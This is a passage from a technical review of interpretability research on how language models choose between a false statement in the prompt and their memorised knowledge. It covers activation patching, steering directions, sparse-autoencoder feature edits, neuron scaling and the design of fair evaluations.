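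They tested this by back-patching, which copies activations from a later layer into an earlier one. They ran each model on the picture without the false statement, then inserted the picture's activations from the second half of the layers at the first layer of a run that included the statement. This gave the model a recognisable Eiffel Tower from the first layer. Memorised answers became less common, and their rate approached the rate for names when the activations came from late enough layers. The effect was weaker in Ministral, where patching from the last layers also produced more answers that matched neither source.

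Changing the prompt gave similar results. When the false statement referred to "the entity pictured" and included the same picture as the question, the models followed it more often in questions with pictures and less often in questions with names. Using a different photograph of the same person or building weakened the effect. Attention apparently connects the two pictures early on only if they match closely.

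Gemma-3-27B supports the account, because it showed no gap and its MLPs were suppressed for both names and pictures. Some other process must explain birth years, because the models almost always took these from the prompt in both formats, and ablating the MLPs did not move the models towards the prompt's answer. The filters removed more than 90% of the original examples for every model, leaving mainly well-known subjects and facts.

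### Attention, MLPs and the two sources

The image experiments are hard to reconcile with a simple competition between MLPs that recall facts and attention heads that copy the prompt. Attention to the false statement favoured the prompt's answer mainly by changing what the MLPs added. When Jin and colleagues blocked attention to the last position, they would not have separated this effect from copying, because the suppression happens at the position of the subject's name.

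Attention heads can also store facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes another head that stores part of a fact, with weights that map countries to capitals. It produced some capitals even from a country's bare embedding, before any MLP could have added information. A second head in the same model also moved the country's name to the final position, but its weights contained no such mapping. This second head was active in many tasks, including some that relied only on the prompt, and mostly amplified whichever answer was already most likely.

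Only attention can move information from the prompt to a later token, but MLPs can change that information on the way and alter the model's confidence in it at the end. Both attention and MLPs can add memorised facts.

An attention head that shifts the output toward the prompt's answer might copy that answer, or it might weaken recall by changing the input to later MLPs. Researchers can tell these apart by removing the head and then restoring the later MLP outputs to their values from before the removal. If the head works by copying, the prompt's answer should still become less likely.

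## Steering a model between its prompt and its memory

In a knowledge conflict, some heads and neurons promote the prompt's answer and others promote the memorised one. The model may output whichever answer receives more total support from these components. Alternatively, it might select a source before it retrieves either answer. An experimenter who found the signal that controls this selection could change the model's choice without editing a fact or switching off a head.

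### One direction for the choice of source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a signal by telling a model which source to use. Each prompt contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. If the statement said that the capital of France is London, the model had to answer "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to use it. They counted a question as correct only if the model got both versions right, so a model that always copied its answer from the context would score zero.

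They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, then patched activations between runs that differed only in the instruction. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer. But when they switched the model to the prompt's answer this way, that answer stayed improbable in the residual stream until after layer 24. Apparently, the middle layers brought in the instruction and later layers loaded the matching answer.

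Next, they trained a vector u of length 1 at layer 16, so that patching only the stream's component along u would switch the source. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

> h′ = h − (u·h) u + c u

This replaces the component along u with a fixed value c, which was 6 for the prompt's answer and −6 for the memorised one. The model answered 83% of questions correctly in both versions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. Steering along the same direction scored 73% in the instruct model before fine-tuning, well above that model's score with written instructions. In the base model it scored 0% unless the prompt included worked examples. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions.

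### How a direction can select an answer it does not contain

A toy attention head shows how one number can control whether a model uses its prompt or its memory. Suppose a late head can attend to two words in the prompt. Attending to "London" makes it copy the city, while attending to "France" makes it produce "Paris" from its weights. Its attention scores are c/3 for "London" and −c/3 for "France", where c is the residual stream's component along u. The head gives "London" 98% of its attention at c = 6, 50% at c = 0 and 2% at c = −6.

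The number 6 contains no information about either city. If the prompt said that the capital of Poland is Oslo, the same value would select Oslo over Warsaw. So u carries a control signal, while the content comes from the prompt's tokens and the model's weights. Wei and colleagues drew the same distinction between routing and content. Minder and colleagues' results fit this description, because the same two values of c worked for questions about 23 kinds of relation, and no single number could encode all those answers. Their experiments don't show which later components read u, which could be attention heads or the gates of MLP neurons.

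A direction found by optimisation may also open a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That is less likely here because the stream's component along u differed between the two instructions in unedited runs, and the size of this difference correlated with accuracy at 0.91 across versions of the model. But this evidence only covers written instructions. Without an instruction, the model still has to choose between the prompt and its memory, and it may use a different mechanism to do so.

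In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested the apparent authority of the source, a signal closer to this default choice. They estimated directions for authority from prompts whose context agreed with the model's memory. They then swapped the naturally occurring values along those directions between paired conflicting prompts that differed in authority. This reproduced 30–68% of the shift that authority itself caused in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, while matched controls reproduced almost none. The unedited models therefore seem to use these directions, though not exclusively.

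*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) builds its direction more simply, as the difference in mean activations between questions alone and the same questions after a conflicting passage. Only the second group includes a passage, so the direction may partly represent the presence of a passage. Shih, Winnicki and Cao avoided this problem by using prompts where the sources agree.

### Features, layers and neurons

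Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used the model's own choices instead of instructions to find features for steering. They gave the model passages that contradicted its memory and sorted the runs by whether its answer came from the passage or from memory. They then encoded the residual stream at the last token with a sparse autoencoder and kept the features that best predicted the choice. Some of these features were more active when the model followed the passage, and others when it used its memory.

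To steer towards memory, the SpARE method subtracts the features for following the passage and adds the features for memory. It subtracts no more of a passage feature than is present and adds only enough of a memory feature to reach its usual level. If a passage feature has an activation of 3 and averages 4 when the model follows the passage, SpARE subtracts 3. If a memory feature is at 0.5 and averages 2 when the model uses its memory, SpARE adds 1.5. A strength setting then scales the whole edit. When the researchers made the same edit on every input, regardless of the current activations, the results were close to those without steering.

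The main test was NQSwap, a set of passages in which a wrong name replaces the right answer. Without steering, Llama3-8B gave the passage's answer 43% of the time and the memorised answer 27%. Steering with SpARE towards the passage raised the first figure to 78%, and steering towards memory raised the second to 48%. Activation addition reached 52% and 38%.

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built vectors as SpARE does but chose the layers differently. They trained a small autoencoder on each layer to turn activations into a series of discrete codes, then ranked layers by how well the codes predicted the model's behaviour. This added layers 5, 11 and 12 to SpARE's layers 13 to 16. The two scores on NQSwap rose by about two points each, to 80% and 49%, with a reported uncertainty of around 1.5 points. REAL also edited seven layers instead of four, so a fair control would add three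 arbitrary layers to SpARE.

The agreement about layers is more informative than the small gain. Minder and colleagues used a closely related Llama model and a different contrast, and their layers, 12 to 16, are almost the same as SpARE's. Layers around the middle of such models may therefore determine whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory.

An earlier method, *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), used individual MLP neurons. It scored them much as Dai and colleagues had scored knowledge neurons, but raised each activation from its value for the question alone to its value with the context added. It then selected up to 16 neurons that scored highly on many examples and multiplied their weights by between 2 and 20.

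The main test asked models to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word that the prompt specified. Strengthening the selected neurons raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 25% to 56% and cut its use of the familiar ending from 51% to 19%. Strengthening random neurons made little difference. Most of the selected neurons were in the last layers, so they may amplify whatever attention has already copied instead of controlling the choice between prompt and memory. The method steers only towards the prompt, and it can make a model worse at other tasks. LLaMA-3-8B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 51% to 37%.

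| Method | Unit | Model and test | Towards the prompt | Towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | One direction in layer 16 | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, false paragraphs | 83% right in both directions | (same figure) |
| SpARE | Autoencoder features in 4 layers | Llama3-8B, NQSwap | 43% to 78% | 27% to 48% |
| REAL | Autoencoder features in 7 layers | Llama3-8B, NQSwap | 43% to 80% | 27% to 49% |
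| IRCAN | Up to 16 MLP neurons | LLaMA-2-7B, altered proverbs | 25% to 56% | Not tested |

We can't rank the methods from these figures because the tests and models differ. Still, the single direction did well under the strictest scoring, which requires getting both versions of a question right. Under that scoring, SpARE could get at most 48% on NQSwap, the lower of its two results.

### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

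Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared the two directions of steering in three small models, Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B. They built their vectors from 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of relation. Each example placed a wrong answer in two sentences. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence said that the ridge is in the Americas. The irrelevant one said that the Americas had become a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is

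> v = (average activation with irrelevant sentences) − (average activation with relevant sentences)

Adding v should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and answer from memory, and subtracting it should make the model copy from the context. The researchers computed separate vectors for the tokens of the wrong answer, the tokens of the subject and the last token, and applied each at the matching position.

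The recall tests used confident false statements that the model normally copied. The copying tests used vague sentences that it normally ignored, such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry". Steering toward copying needed a strength of only −3, worked from any of the three positions and barely affected fluency. Steering toward recall needed a strength of 30, worked only at the tokens of the wrong answer and made the text much less fluent. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the output became incoherent.

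Steering produced the memorised answer more often than the copied one, so "easier" does not refer to copying's success rate. In Gemma2-2B, with the question before the context, steering produced the memorised answer in up to 66% of cases and the copied answer in up to 34%. With the context first, these maximums fell to 54% and 3%. However, the two tasks were not equally hard, because the vague sentences didn't answer the question.

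After the recall edit, attention to the wrong answer collapsed in later layers and attention to the subject rose, while the MLPs' contribution changed only slightly. The edit therefore seems to hide the prompt's answer from the model, which then falls back on its memory. The edit's vector is 30 times the average difference between the two kinds of sentence, so it may simply make the answer's tokens unreadable, whatever its direction. Testing a random vector of the same length at the same position would show whether the direction matters.

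The asymmetry may arise partly because the prompt's answer enters the model at one place, and every head that copies it has to read from there, so an edit at that place can block them all. Heads and MLPs in many layers contribute to a memorised fact, so no single position lets an edit strengthen them together. Copying, by contrast, needs only a signal that the context is relevant, and that signal can apparently reach the copying heads from several positions. These are inferences from where the edits worked, not measurements of how many units take part in each process.

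The prompts also told the model to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so steering towards recall had to override an instruction, as Farahani and colleagues acknowledge. But other studies found a similar asymmetry. Zhao and colleagues report that every method they tried was less effective at steering towards memory than towards the prompt. Minder and colleagues' direction worked at the last token both towards memory and towards the prompt, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that the last token is too late for inducing recall.

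### The default depends on the conflict

Before steering, models differ greatly in how often they follow a false statement in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies disagree about this because they test different kinds of conflict. When the model only reads one document, the document's quality matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer, how well known the fact is matters more. When the task specifies a source, that instruction outweighs everything else.

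The evidence on document quality comes from earlier studies. Models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in an existing passage. They followed the document about 96% of the time when researchers wrote a fluent passage around the false answer. Jeripity Venkata's experiments tested the other two factors. Five models answered 450 questions, each with a one-sentence false statement, and 100 questions with an instruction about which source to use. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

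| Model | False statement alone | After stating its own answer | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. GPT-5.5 followed the false statement 98.2% of the time when the prompt reported its earlier answer, but 84.0% when that answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. After stating its own answer, Llama followed the false statement on 85% of the most obscure facts but only 54% of the best-known ones.

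An intervention tested on one kind of conflict may therefore fail on another. NQSwap uses passages with swapped names, the kind that models are least likely to follow. On Macnoise, another conflict benchmark, Llama3-8B already followed the passage 69% of the time without steering, and SpARE's gain towards memory was 12 points, compared with 21 on NQSwap. Adding prompt examples that favoured the passage made the model follow it more often on NQSwap (73% of the time, up from 43%) but less often on Macnoise (52%, down from 69%). None of the steering tests above had the model give an answer before it saw the conflicting text.

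### What a convincing test needs

A test should include prompts that are wrong as well as prompts that are right. Suppose a model follows the prompt 60% of the time and otherwise answers from memory, and a vector raises that rate to 90%. If the prompt is always right and the memory always wrong, accuracy also rises from 60% to 90%. If each source is right half the time, accuracy is 50% with or without the vector, because the model follows the prompt more often but is no better at telling which source is correct. IRCAN's tests always treated the prompt as right, so they could not show whether the model had improved at telling the two apart.

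Researchers also have to count answers that match neither source. About 31% of Llama3-8B's unsteered answers on NQSwap matched neither. When Zhao and colleagues only removed the features for the unwanted source, the model never gave either answer, so counting only unwanted answers would make this look like a complete success. In Gemma-2B, IRCAN reduced familiar proverb endings by 5.5 points but increased correct ones by only 1.5. After stating its own answer, DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases, so its 53.4% in the table doesn't mean it answered from memory in all the remaining cases.

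A test needs random vectors, exchanges of natural values, and conflicts between prompt and memory that weren't used to build the vector, such as coherent passages or a conversation in which the model has already answered. Fouilhé and colleagues note that the documents in a prompt can also contradict each other. Following the prompt then doesn't determine an answer, and a vector that only controls the choice between prompt and memory can't resolve the contradiction.

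Finally, steering should be compared with a written instruction, which takes almost no effort to add. Telling Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini to use their own knowledge cut false answers to 12% or less. Llama and DeepSeek still gave the false answer in 51% and 71% of cases, so steering has more room to help with models like these.
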